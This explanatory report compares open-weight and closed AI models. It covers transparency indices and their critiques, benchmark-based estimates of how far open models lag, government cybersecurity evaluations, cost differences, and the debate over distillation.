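Developers have released too many models to compare all their release documents by hand, so several groups have drawn up fixed lists of questions and scored many developers or models against them. The best known of these audits is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton launched in October 2023. A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many tasks. Most are language models, though some produce images. The latest edition of the Index dates from December 2025. In October 2026, two other researchers applied some of its questions to 41 downloadable models, including GPT-NeoX-20B and BLOOM.

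### How the Index works

The Index team scores companies, judging each by one flagship model. It answers 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, about what the company has made public, and each yes earns a point. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, sort the indicators into three domains:

- 34 "upstream" indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data, computation, code and money.
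- 30 "model" indicators cover its design, abilities and risks, and how the company released it.
- 36 "downstream" indicators cover what happens afterwards, such as who uses the model, for what, and how the company enforces its rules.

Each indicator has a written standard. To earn the point for public datasets, for example, a company must name the five largest it used. Companies earn points for disclosing information, whatever that information shows. Only IBM and Writer, which both sell models to businesses, earned the point for disclosing cost. IBM reported about $10 million for one of its Granite models, and Writer reported $7–8 million.

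For the 2025 edition, the team asked 23 companies to write reports on themselves. Seven agreed, or 30%, down from 74% in 2024, according to the results page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The team thought six more companies were too important to leave out, so it wrote their reports using their websites, papers and model cards. Others, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, declined and have no score.

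An AI agent searched the same public material on those six companies. For each company, on average, it missed information the researchers had found for 8 indicators and found information they had missed for 13. Not all of that extra information would have earned a point, but careful people evidently overlook a good deal when a company's disclosures are scattered across many pages.

Two researchers scored every indicator separately. They agreed 89.4% of the time and settled the other 138 cases by discussion. Each company then received its provisional scores, with reasons, and had a week to respond. On average, companies clarified or corrected their disclosures on about 19 indicators, which raised the average score by 9.7 points. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19 points.

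### Why the yearly averages are hard to compare

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025 (given as 40 in the 2025 paper's abstract). Much of the rise and fall came from changes in the Index, so the scores alone don't show that transparency improved sharply and then collapsed.

In 2023 the team scored ten companies on information it could find in public. In 2024 it asked companies for reports, which could include information they had not published before. Companies disclosed new information for 16.6 indicators on average, which explains much of the rise in scores. In 2025 the team kept only nine indicators unchanged, reworked material from the old list into 36 more, and added 55 new ones. Some requirements became stricter. A company could once earn a point by stating that its language model was capable of "text generation", but it must now list the abilities it specifically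 trained for after the main stage of training.

The companies changed too. Four of the 13 were new in 2025, and they averaged only 21.5. Wan and colleagues give both years' results for eight of the other nine. Their average fell from about 53 to 47, a smaller drop than the headline 17 points, and even that mixes easier questions with harder ones. Some individual scores changed far more, with IBM rising by 31 points and Writer by 16, while Meta fell by 29 and Mistral by 37. The team scored an open-weight Mistral model in 2024 and a closed one, Medium 3, in 2025.

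Individual disclosures are better evidence of a decline, because they don't depend on how the team scored them. AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data in 2024 (1.2 trillion tokens) but not in 2025. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the provider of GPT-4's computing but named no provider for o3, its flagship in the 2025 edition. Meta reported using 16,000 processors for an earlier model, but for Llama 4 it reported the type of processor and the total hours, not how many it used.

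### The lead of open-weight developers

Five of the 13 companies had an open-weight flagship in 2025 and eight had a closed one.

| Company and flagship | Release | Who wrote the report | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | Open-weight | Company | 95 |
| Writer, Palmyra X5 | Closed | Company | 72 |
| AI21 Labs, Jamba 1.6 | Open-weight | Company | 66 |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | Closed | Index team | 46 |
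| Google, Gemini 2.5 | Closed | Company | 41 |
| Amazon, Nova Premier | Closed | Company | 39 |
| OpenAI, o3 | Closed | Company | 35 |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-R1 | Open-weight | Index team | 32 |
| Meta, Llama 4 | Open-weight | Company | 31 |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | Open-weight | Index team | 26 |
| Mistral, Medium 3 | Closed | Index team | 18 |
| Midjourney, V7 (images) | Closed | Index team | 14 |
| xAI, Grok 3 | Closed | Index team | 14 |

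Wan and colleagues report that IBM and AI21 Labs average 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba average 30. The unrounded figures are 80.5 and 29.67. These and the overall mean are enough to work out the average for the closed developers:

- All 13 companies: 13 × 40.69 ≈ 529 points
- Five open-weight developers: (2 × 80.5) + (3 × 29.67) ≈ 250 points, an average of 50
- Eight closed developers: 529 − 250 = 279 points, an average of 34.9

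The individual scores add up to the same totals. Elsewhere, the paper gives the two open-weight groups scores of 82.5 and 25.3, but the company scores do not support those figures.

Open-weight developers lead by about 15 points on average, but only because of IBM and AI21 Labs. Without those two, the open-weight average falls to 29.7, below the closed average. Writer similarly raises the closed average, and excluding it as well leaves the groups almost equal, at 29.7 for three open-weight developers and 29.6 for seven closed ones. With all developers included, the closed group has the higher median, 37 to 32.

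The three highest-scoring companies also all sell mainly to other businesses. A business that builds a product on a model takes on some of the model's legal and practical risks, so it has reason to ask where the data came from. Wan and colleagues offer this as one explanation for the high scores. But Amazon also sells mainly to businesses and scored only 39, so having business customers doesn't guarantee disclosure. Thirteen companies are too few to separate the effect of customers from the effect of releasing weights. The scores do show that a company can publish its weights and explain little about them, as Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba did.

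### What both kinds of developer leave out

Companies scored worst on training data. They earned an average of 15% of the points on the five indicators for the data's size, languages, subject matter, accessibility and replicability, and eight of the 13 companies earned none. AI21 Labs was one of the eight, despite its high total score. Of these five items, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta disclosed only the size of their data. Only IBM named the sources of the data it had licensed.

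Developers disclosed almost as little about computation, scoring 26%. Only IBM and Writer reported how much they used for the final training run. The developers that disclosed least about computation were also those whose models probably took the most, according to Epoch AI's outside estimates.

Companies earned 25% of the points on usage data, and none published detailed statistics on how much people use its flagship model. Open-weight developers cannot see what people do with downloaded weights, which justifies some of these omissions. Closed providers handle the requests themselves and still publish little, although Anthropic has released an analysis of a million conversations. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) reviewed how 13 organisations document their models' effects on the world. It found that progress was uneven and that organisations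 increasingly share such information privately.

No company adequately disclosed the overlap between its training data and the tests used to evaluate its model. Without that figure, readers cannot tell how much of a high score comes from memorization. Twelve of the 13 companies published results on their models' abilities, but only IBM and AI21 Labs also published the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests.

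Anthropic said it withheld information on 27 indicators because the information is proprietary and keeping it private protects its competitive position. Google argued that details of training data could help people poison that data by planting harmful text where developers will collect it, and that figures on computation and design could help rivals reverse-engineer its models. Wan and colleagues point out that IBM earned all 34 upstream points, so full disclosure is possible for at least one company. But IBM may have had less to lose than companies whose flagship models compete to be the most capable.

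### GPT-NeoX-20B and BLOOM beside newer models

The Index team does not score nonprofit or academic developers, because their practices differ from those of companies. That excludes the models that disclose most. Islam and Zaman (2026) filled part of this gap in *What Carries Forward?* by scoring individual releases. They scored 41 open-weight models on the 24 indicators from the 2025 Index that bear on pretraining, the main stage of training before any fine-tuning. They used ChatGPT to search the documents and propose scores, and both researchers checked every score.

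They called 14 of the releases "open source/reproducible" because outsiders had substantial access to the training code and to the training data or information about that data. These releases averaged 16.07 points out of 24, and all scored at least 14. The other 27, which offered little beyond weights, averaged 5.19 and scored no higher than 10.

| Release | Score out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Cerebras-GPT (highest) | 18 |
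| Olmo 3 | 17 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 16 |
| Apertus | 15 |
| BLOOM | 14 |
| Llama 1 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 |
| Qwen 3 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3 |

Islam and Zaman acknowledge that the gap is partly built into the scoring, because publishing code and data both puts a release in the first group and earns it points. The comparison over time is more informative. GPT-NeoX-20B and BLOOM, both from 2022, score higher than all 27 weights-only releases, including those from 2026. DeepSeek's models fell from 6 points to 3 over six releases. Across 24 pairs of successive releases from the same developers, scores fell 11 times, rose six times and stayed the same seven times.

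Two releases can have the same total score but disclose different things. Olmo 2 and Olmo 3 both scored 17, but Olmo 3 gained three points, including one for disclosing the subject mix of its data, and lost three others, including one for disclosing the amount of computation. Islam and Zaman credited older documents only where the newer release stated that they still applied, so Olmo 3 may have lost some points only because its developer didn't repeat earlier disclosures.

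Two of Islam and Zaman's results look odd. None of the 14 more open releases earned the point for disclosing the languages in its data, yet BLOOM's paper lists the amount of text in each language. None earned the point for outside access to the data either, although anyone can download Olmo's. These scores understate what a researcher can find out. Either the criteria demand a particular kind of statement or the reviewers missed evidence, which Islam and Zaman accept is possible.

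### Scoring openness part by part

The European Open Source AI Index, which a small team runs from Radboud University in the Netherlands, is closer to an inventory. The team checks 14 parts of each model. Five concern the availability of components such as the data, weights and training code. Six concern documentation, including papers and model cards, and three concern access, including the licence. In an earlier version of the table, an open part counted as one point and a partly open part as half a point.

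BLOOMZ, which is BLOOM fine-tuned to follow instructions, scored 12 points out of 14 in that version. Dingemanse (2024), who helped develop the method, explains the judgement by comparing BLOOMZ with Meta's Llama 3.1. BigScience published the code for training, fine-tuning and running its model, while Meta shared only scripts for running Llama. BigScience also documented its training data at length, whereas Meta described its own as "a new mix of data from publicly available sources". Neither model has a fully open-source licence. Dingemanse concludes that BLOOMZ's claim to be open source is well-founded and that Llama is "at best open weights".

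Sorting each part into open, partly open or closed loses detail. The entry for BLOOMZ describes the base model's data as "made available", but a reader who wants to retrain BLOOM would need to know that BigScience held back more than half of the datasets.

The August 2026 version of the list has more than 120 entries, apparently ordered from most to least open. YuLan-Mini from China comes first, followed by Apertus, BLOOMZ and Olmo 3. BLOOM is thus still near the top four years after its release.

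Apertus and Olmo are the usual recent examples of full disclosure. The Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich built Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, and EPFL's launch announcement, *Apertus*, lists the model's design, weights, training data and training recipes as openly accessible. Olmo led an openness index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2025) with 89 points, because its developer, Ai2, lets others repeat its work and licenses the weights, data and code permissively. NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B v2 scored 67. Full disclosure remains rare among prominent models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of the sixteen notable open releases it examined came with the data recipe that the Open Source AI Definition requires.

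The size of the gap depends on the questions. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scored 39 models on 21 questions drawn from the documentation requirements of the EU's AI Act. Apertus 70B came first with 38 points out of 42, and Google's Gemma 3 27B was not far behind with 31. On Islam and Zaman's questions about pretraining, Apertus scored 15 points and Gemma 3 scored 4. Google documents its model reasonably well for users but poorly for people who want to know how it was made.

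### Do the scores reward paperwork?

In 2023, EleutherAI published *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*, a long critique of the Index's first edition. Nathan Lambert, Stella Biderman and their two co-authors were not neutral, because the Index had scored BLOOMZ and all four had worked on that project or belonged to institutions that had.

Lambert and his colleagues argued that the Index measured how well a company documents a commercial service. A rich company could raise its score by hiring people to write something about each indicator, while a research group that released everything could still do badly. By their count, weights and training data together were worth 3 points out of 100. More than ten questions made no sense for BLOOMZ, such as what share of its applications belonged to each market sector, which BigScience could not know. They rescored BLOOMZ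 themselves and gave it 85. The Index team gave GPT-4 48 points, including half of those available for methods and basic model facts, but Lambert and his colleagues thought researchers would give it zero.

The Index team replied privately that releasing weights earned points on six indicators. EleutherAI's critics found that GPT-4 had received five of those six points, even though OpenAI had not released its weights. The team also said it would give points to a developer that stated it did not store or sell user data. The critics thought it unfair for researchers to lose points for not denying a practice that nobody had suspected them of.

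The 2025 edition is a better answer. Wan and colleagues admit that earlier editions gave points for disclosures "that were not useful", and they raised the standard for several indicators. To get credit for a repeatable test, a company must now publish the code and prompts. They thank Lambert and two other outside researchers for reviewing the new questions.

Wan and colleagues accept that the effort a company puts into reporting still strongly affects its score. In 2025, companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, while those that left the job to the Index team averaged 25. The researchers explain that companies writing reports often disclose information that was not public before, in which case the public does learn something. These companies may also be more open to begin with. On six indicators that depend on things anyone can see, such as published weights or a change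 log, they averaged 4.6 points and the others 3.5.

A new rule strengthens the critics' case. A company can now earn a point by stating that it lacks the information and naming whoever has it. This is fair to a developer that rents its computers and cannot measure their energy use. But Writer earned every point for usage data, even though it says it lacks key information about how its customers use its models. Its full score does not mean that the public knows how much people use its model or what they use it for.

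IBM's results show how much the two kinds of audit can differ. The company has the highest score in the Transparency Index's history, but its Granite models rank only about 71st in the European Open Source AI Index, slightly below DeepSeek-R1, whose developer scored 32 in the Transparency Index. The exact ranks mean little, because the European list includes a newer version of Granite and its order may hide ties. Most of the difference probably comes from what each team counts. The Transparency Index gives many points for written policies on misuse, security, whistleblowers and similar matters, which are useful to a company choosing a supplier. Someone who wants to rebuild or study a model needs the data and code, so the European list is the better guide for that purpose.

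## Benchmark comparisons of open and closed models

Researchers measure how well a model works using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Benchmarks suit this comparison because outsiders can give open and closed models the same tasks. The best closed models have outscored the best open-weight models every year since 2023. Estimates of their lead in 2026 range from about two to seven months, and much of that range comes from differences in method.

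### The three early models

EleutherAI compared GPT-NeoX-20B with FairSeq 13B, a Meta model that had been the largest anyone could freely download. GPT-NeoX-20B did better on 22 of 32 evaluations and worse on four, while the other six showed no clear difference. It trailed FairSeq most on HellaSwag, which asks a model to choose the sensible ending for a short description. The gap was four standard deviations, and EleutherAI's researchers could not explain it.

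GPT-NeoX-20B came fairly close to GPT-3. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, it was right 72% of the time, compared with 75% for the largest GPT-3 model, which has nearly nine times as many weights. GPT-NeoX-20B was also good at arithmetic for its size, which Black and colleagues attributed to the number of equations in the Pile.

BLOOM was as large as GPT-3 but not clearly better. On HELM, a broad set of English tests from Stanford, Le Scao and colleagues found it roughly as accurate as the original GPT-3, which was by then two years old. Newer models, including Meta's OPT and OpenAI's improved versions of GPT-3, did better. They also tested BLOOM on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. It solved 15.5% at the first attempt, about the same as GPT-NeoX-20B, which has one ninth as many weights. Codex, a 12-billion-weight OpenAI model trained on code, solved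 28.8%. BLOOM translated well between some widely spoken languages but very poorly between Swahili and Yoruba, which make up little of its training data.

GPT-4 was far ahead of both GPT-NeoX and BLOOM. It solved 67% of the programming problems in HumanEval. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects where guessing earns 25%, it scored 86.4%, compared with 70% for GPT-3.5.

Open-weight developers took some time to close this gap. *Are open models catching up*, an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, averages scores on four benchmarks from each period, rescaled so that the best result of the period is 100. Llama 2, Meta's largest open-weight model of 2023, averaged 39.9, against 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. DeepSeek-V3, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in December 2024, averaged 94.1, against 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. SemiAnalysis used different tests for each period, so scores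 from different periods are not directly comparable.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark cannot rank models if it is too hard for all of them or if they have all nearly solved it. Comparing models across several years therefore means joining many benchmarks together. Epoch AI does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

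expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch estimates all the values together from the results of models tested on some of the same benchmarks, so a good score on a hard benchmark counts for more than a good score on an easy one.

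The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch set the scale by assigning 130 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5. Epoch refits the whole index when new results come in, so existing scores can shift slightly. A model needs at least four benchmark results to get a score. A specialised model can score low even if it excels in its field.

Epoch's September 2026 table starts in 2023, so it leaves out GPT-NeoX-20B and BLOOM. The original GPT-4 scores 126.19. Epoch notes that GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year, longer than any model since. The first open-weight model in the table to pass it, Llama 3.1 405B, scores 128.97. Meta released it in July 2024, 16 months after GPT-4.

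Capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of performance and an open-weight model matching it. It depends heavily on the level chosen. Llama 3.1 405B reached GPT-4's level 16 months after GPT-4, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the first closed model to score higher than Llama 3.1 405B, had come out only 33 days before it. Closed models had made little progress for a year after GPT-4, so an open-weight model that caught up with GPT-4 was also close to the newest closed models.

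Epoch's best-known estimate is that open-weight models lagged the best models by an average of four months from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, Epoch took the highest-scoring open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. To judge significance, it repeatedly resampled its benchmark results and refitted the index. Epoch counted an open-weight model as having caught up with an older leader if it came out ahead in at least 5% of these refits. Under a stricter rule, which required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag was six months.

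The score difference over the same period averaged 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. In October 2025, Epoch had found an average lag of three months and a difference of about 7 points since January 2023. The lag therefore grew slightly in early 2026.

### One lag worked out by hand

Moonshot AI released the open-weight Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026. The table below shows the closed models relevant to measuring how far it lags. The scores come from the data Epoch used for its four-month estimate, except GPT-5 Pro's, which comes from a later table.

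| Model | Released | ECI score | Error range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.00 | 146.38–157.62 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 150.48 | 147.41–157.34 |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 149.71 | 146.98–156.51 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.45 | 150.79–161.36 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 153.72 | 150.93–161.15 |
| Kimi K2.6 (open-weight) | 20 April 2026 | 151.60 | 148.44–159.28 |

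GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all score below Kimi K2.6's 151.60, so Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the first closed model to pass that score. Gemini 3 Pro was released on 18 November and Kimi K2.6 on 20 April, 153 days (about five months) later.

The error ranges make the lag much less certain. If Kimi K2.6's true score were 148.44, the bottom of its range, GPT-5 would have been the first closed model to pass it, and the lag would be 256 days. If it were 159.28, the top, Kimi K2.6 would have been better than every closed model released by its launch date, and there would be no lag.

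That exercise exaggerates the uncertainty, because if Epoch has misjudged a benchmark's difficulty, the scores of all the models that took it move together and their order may not change. Epoch therefore compares models within each refit instead of comparing their separate ranges. Its September table also has narrower ranges. It puts Kimi K2.6 at 151.00, with a range of 149.37 to 152.57, which gives a lag of five to eight and a half months if the closed models' scores are treated as exact. But those scores are uncertain too, and Gemini 3 Pro's range overlaps with Kimi K2.6's. Counting the two as equal moves the comparison to the next record-holder, GPT-5.2, and shortens the lag to 130 days, which is close to Epoch's average.

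Even with exact scores, the measured gap between open and closed models would depend on the method. Kimi K2.6 falls between two closed record-holders, so its lag is 153 days counted from the one above it or 195 days counted from the one below. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous writer scaling01 points out that the first count understates the gap and the second overstates it. scaling01 prefers to compare smooth trend lines fitted to each group of models, while accepting that this can hide a sudden change.

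### The gap at the end of 2026

At the start of September 2026, the best open-weight model in Epoch AI's table was Moonshot's Kimi K3, which scored 157.33. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 162.48, about five points more. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*, reported that it scored a record 174.

The record is 17 points above Kimi K3's score, but Kimi K3 came out in July and was no longer the best open-weight model. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 4 November. A December comparison therefore has to use a different index.

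In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared open-weight and closed models on 3 December using the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model with 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model was Amazon's Ergo with 323, a level that closed models had reached 177 days earlier.

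Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag was 64 days when its weights came out. A lag is shortest on the day of an open-weight release and then grows by a day every day until the next one. Lags measured at release, like most of Raschka's, are therefore shorter than averages over time, like Epoch's. Moonshot had offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its API since 23 October, 12 days before it released the weights. Counting from then would cut the lag to 52 days, but the model was closed until the weights came out.

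The choice of index can matter even more. Raschka puts the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 130 days behind closed models at its release in January 2025, counting from the release of o1-preview, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering. On Epoch's index, o1-preview scores below DeepSeek-R1. The first closed model to score above DeepSeek-R1 is the full version of o1, released 34 days earlier. The two indexes combine different tests, and their small disagreement about o1-preview changes the lag by about three months.

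Kimi K3.1 Pro did even better on Artificial Analysis' main Intelligence Index. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that it scored 55 in October, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, both at 53. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58. Willison, a software developer, noted that no open-weight model had come so close to the leaders before, although the weights had been promised but not yet released.

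In June, Dborin (2026), a founder of the AI company Doubleword, extrapolated the shrinking gap between open and closed models on the Intelligence Index in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* and found that it would reach zero on that date. He did not quite believe the result. He repeated the calculation for 18 individual benchmarks and found that the average lag had stayed just under five months for the whole period. Much of the improvement on the Intelligence Index came from coding. On 3 December, open-weight models were still three months behind on Raschka's measure.

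### Cybersecurity

Governments have tested hacking ability more carefully than most other abilities. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first comparison of open and closed models in 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses two kinds of test to assess two open-weight models, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

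The first is a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. AISI graded their difficulty by the experience a person would typically need, from a technical background with little knowledge of security to ten or more years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best closed models of four months earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

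The second kind of test is a simulated company network that the model must attack from start to finish without help. The one AISI describes in most detail, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps in order. AISI estimates it would take a human expert 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a lag of nearly seven months. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did worse than a weaker closed model from seven months earlier.

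AISI's overall estimate is therefore four to seven months. Its unpublished tests of models from January to September 2025 had found six to ten months. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. The results also don't show whether a model that stops partway lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has lost track of a long plan. The networks have no defenders trying to stop the attack.

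The comparison also covers only older closed models, since GLM-5.2 matched those from February 2026. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest gains in hacking ability that AISI had ever measured. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will match those gains as quickly.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports early evidence from a joint test of Kimi K3 by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On ExploitBench, which asks models to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's code into working attacks, the leading US models averaged 76.2%, Kimi K3 32.2% and GLM-5.2 24.4%. The leading US models gained full control of the target in 20 of the 41 cases, and Kimi K3 never did. On "The Last Ones", the leading US models reached step 28.5 on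 average, Kimi K3 step 17 and GLM-5.2 step 11. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten runs.

Epoch AI's summary page, *Open-weight models*, reports that GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on Epoch's separate cybersecurity index in October 2026, with a score that closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. This lag is longer than the four months Epoch reports in general, and is at the upper end of AISI's range. Epoch also found a longer lag outside cybersecurity. Open-weight models were about seven months behind on a test of whether models could follow the assembly of IKEA furniture from 60 photographs.

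### Public and private tests

CAISI, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, tested GLM-5.2 on a wider range of subjects. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model's overall ability at about the level of GPT-5.2, a closed model released six months earlier. The gap varied greatly between tests.

| Test | Subject | Public? | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
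|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS AIME 2025 | Mathematics | Yes | 98.6 | 99.5 | 100.0 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | Yes | 95.5 | 97.7 | 96.4 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | Yes | 97.8 | 95.0 | 98.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | Science | Yes | 91.4 | 92.9 | 95.5 |
| FrontierScience | Science | Yes | 74.5 | 83.0 | 79.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | Yes | 75.3 | 89.6 | 81.0 |
| ExploitBench | Hacking | Yes | 21.4 | 57.2 | 40.7 |
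| PortBench | Software | No | 41.7 | 80.1 | 78.0 |

GLM-5.2 scores nearly as high as the closed models on the three mathematics tests and beats Mythos Preview on one of them. On PortBench, which asks a model to rewrite a program in another programming language, it scores about half as high as the closed models. CAISI wrote PortBench and has not published it.

Questions from a public test can end up in the training data, or developers can tune a model to that style of question. Epoch warns that open-weight developers seem to do more of this, so its index may understate the real gap. The two software tests fit this explanation. GLM-5.2 trails GPT-5.5 by 6 points on the public one and by 36 on the private one. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in ability, but CAISI, using its own software benchmark, found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6.

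Secrecy cannot be the only difference, though, because GLM-5.2 is also 36 points behind Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, which is public. ExploitBench and PortBench are both hard enough for a better model to score well above a good one, while the mathematics tests leave almost no room for such a gap. OTIS AIME has only 30 questions, so each is worth more than 3 points. All the models in the table answer nearly all of them correctly, so near parity there mainly shows that the test is too easy for current models.

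Closed models also change rank when the questions are private. Claude Opus 4.8 beats GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified, 87.1 to 81.0, but loses to it on the private PortBench, 60.7 to 78.0. PortBench tests only one rather unusual skill, and a fair estimate of how much open-weight models gain from public questions would require several private tests matched in difficulty to public ones.

### Task length, test setup and unreleased models

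AISI's results suggest that open-weight models fall further behind as tasks get longer, from four months on short tasks to nearly seven on a simulated network. Mozilla estimated a lag of 4.4 months using data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. That lag means closed models could handle tasks about 1.7 times as long. Mozilla found that either kind of model was adequate for jobs of less than eight hours. METR's tasks and AISI's networks test different skills, so task length alone probably does not explain why Mozilla's estimate is lower than AISI's network result.

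How a tester runs a model can change its score by as much as the gap being measured. CAISI used Z.ai's recommended mathematics prompt, which tells the model how to lay out its answer. Without it, GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower, enough to turn near parity into a clear deficit. CAISI's scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers', probably because it gives models different instructions, tools and token limits. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it did not tune its setup for them. For the closed models, CAISI switched off the outer layer of safeguards to measure their full ability, so paying customers get less help with hacking than the scores imply.

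Closed developers also have models that outsiders cannot use or test. Epoch includes only models with enough public results, and warns that this is another reason its estimate of the lag may be too low. Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, while anyone could buy access to GPT-5.5. In CAISI's table, the two are almost equal on PortBench, so leaving out Mythos Preview would hardly change the gap. On ExploitBench, leaving it out would cut GLM-5.2's deficit from 36 points to 19. The size of the gap therefore depends on whether the comparison covers what developers can build or only what the public can use.

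These differences in method make it hard to tell whether open-weight models are catching up. AISI found that the lag in hacking had shrunk since 2025, while Epoch found that the general lag had grown slightly. Mozilla estimated that the length of task open-weight models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed models, which would close the gap if that continued. Brand and Lambert (2026) report in *Latest open artifacts (#21)* that CAISI found the gap widening when it assessed DeepSeek V4. But CAISI was comparing Chinese models with American ones. Most leading open-weight models are Chinese, but some Chinese models are closed and some American ones, such as Ergo, are open-weight. Epoch found that Chinese models of all kinds have been an average of seven months behind American ones since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

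### Cost

Open-weight models are often much cheaper for similar performance, although the saving varies widely. AISI compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro cost $0.28, about one forty-fifth as much. A full run on a simulated network cost roughly $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open-weight models elsewhere, so its actual costs may have differed.

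The newest models have a smaller price advantage. According to Willison, Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, which is half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 but the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. A low price per token also saves less if the model produces more tokens. Artificial Analysis reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model produced 150 million tokens on the Intelligence Index tests, against a median of 87 million for comparable models, and cost $2.11 per task.

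People who want to run a model on their own computer face a longer lag, because the leading open-weight models are far too large to run there. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of the leading models within a year.

### How much distillation explains

Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, could help explain how open-weight developers stay only a few months behind. A developer can send many questions to a closed model's API, collect the answers, and fine-tune its own model to produce similar ones. The developer can then skip much of the work of discovering what good answers look like, but it cannot start until the closed model is available, so it would always be somewhat behind.

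US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of using outputs from Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3. The Decoder argues that the joint government test supports the accusation. Kimi K3 did well on general benchmarks but badly at writing cyberattacks. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so Claude's answers would include plenty of ordinary programming but very little advanced hacking. A model trained on those answers would have roughly the same strengths and weaknesses as Kimi K3.

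Epoch's estimates of training compute are also consistent with distillation, because a developer that trains its model on another model's answers might well need less compute. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on the index with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. GPT-5 scored 150 with about 6.6 × 10²⁵, more than 11 times as many, although Epoch labels that estimate speculative. But Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 nearly six months after GPT-5, and better training methods could account for some of the difference.

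*On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents*, a sceptical post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that Moonshot would distil other models even if it helped only a little, but doubts that distillation is needed to explain Kimi K3's performance. It argues that the model's practical performance, once its inflated benchmark results are discounted, is about what one would expect from a Moonshot model with 2.8 trillion weights. A preliminary, unofficial ECI score put Kimi K3 exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. If distillation from Fable had given the model a large and unusual boost, its score should have been above the trend. This argument is weaker against distillation in general, because Chinese developers may have been distilling American models all along, in which case the trend already includes the benefit.

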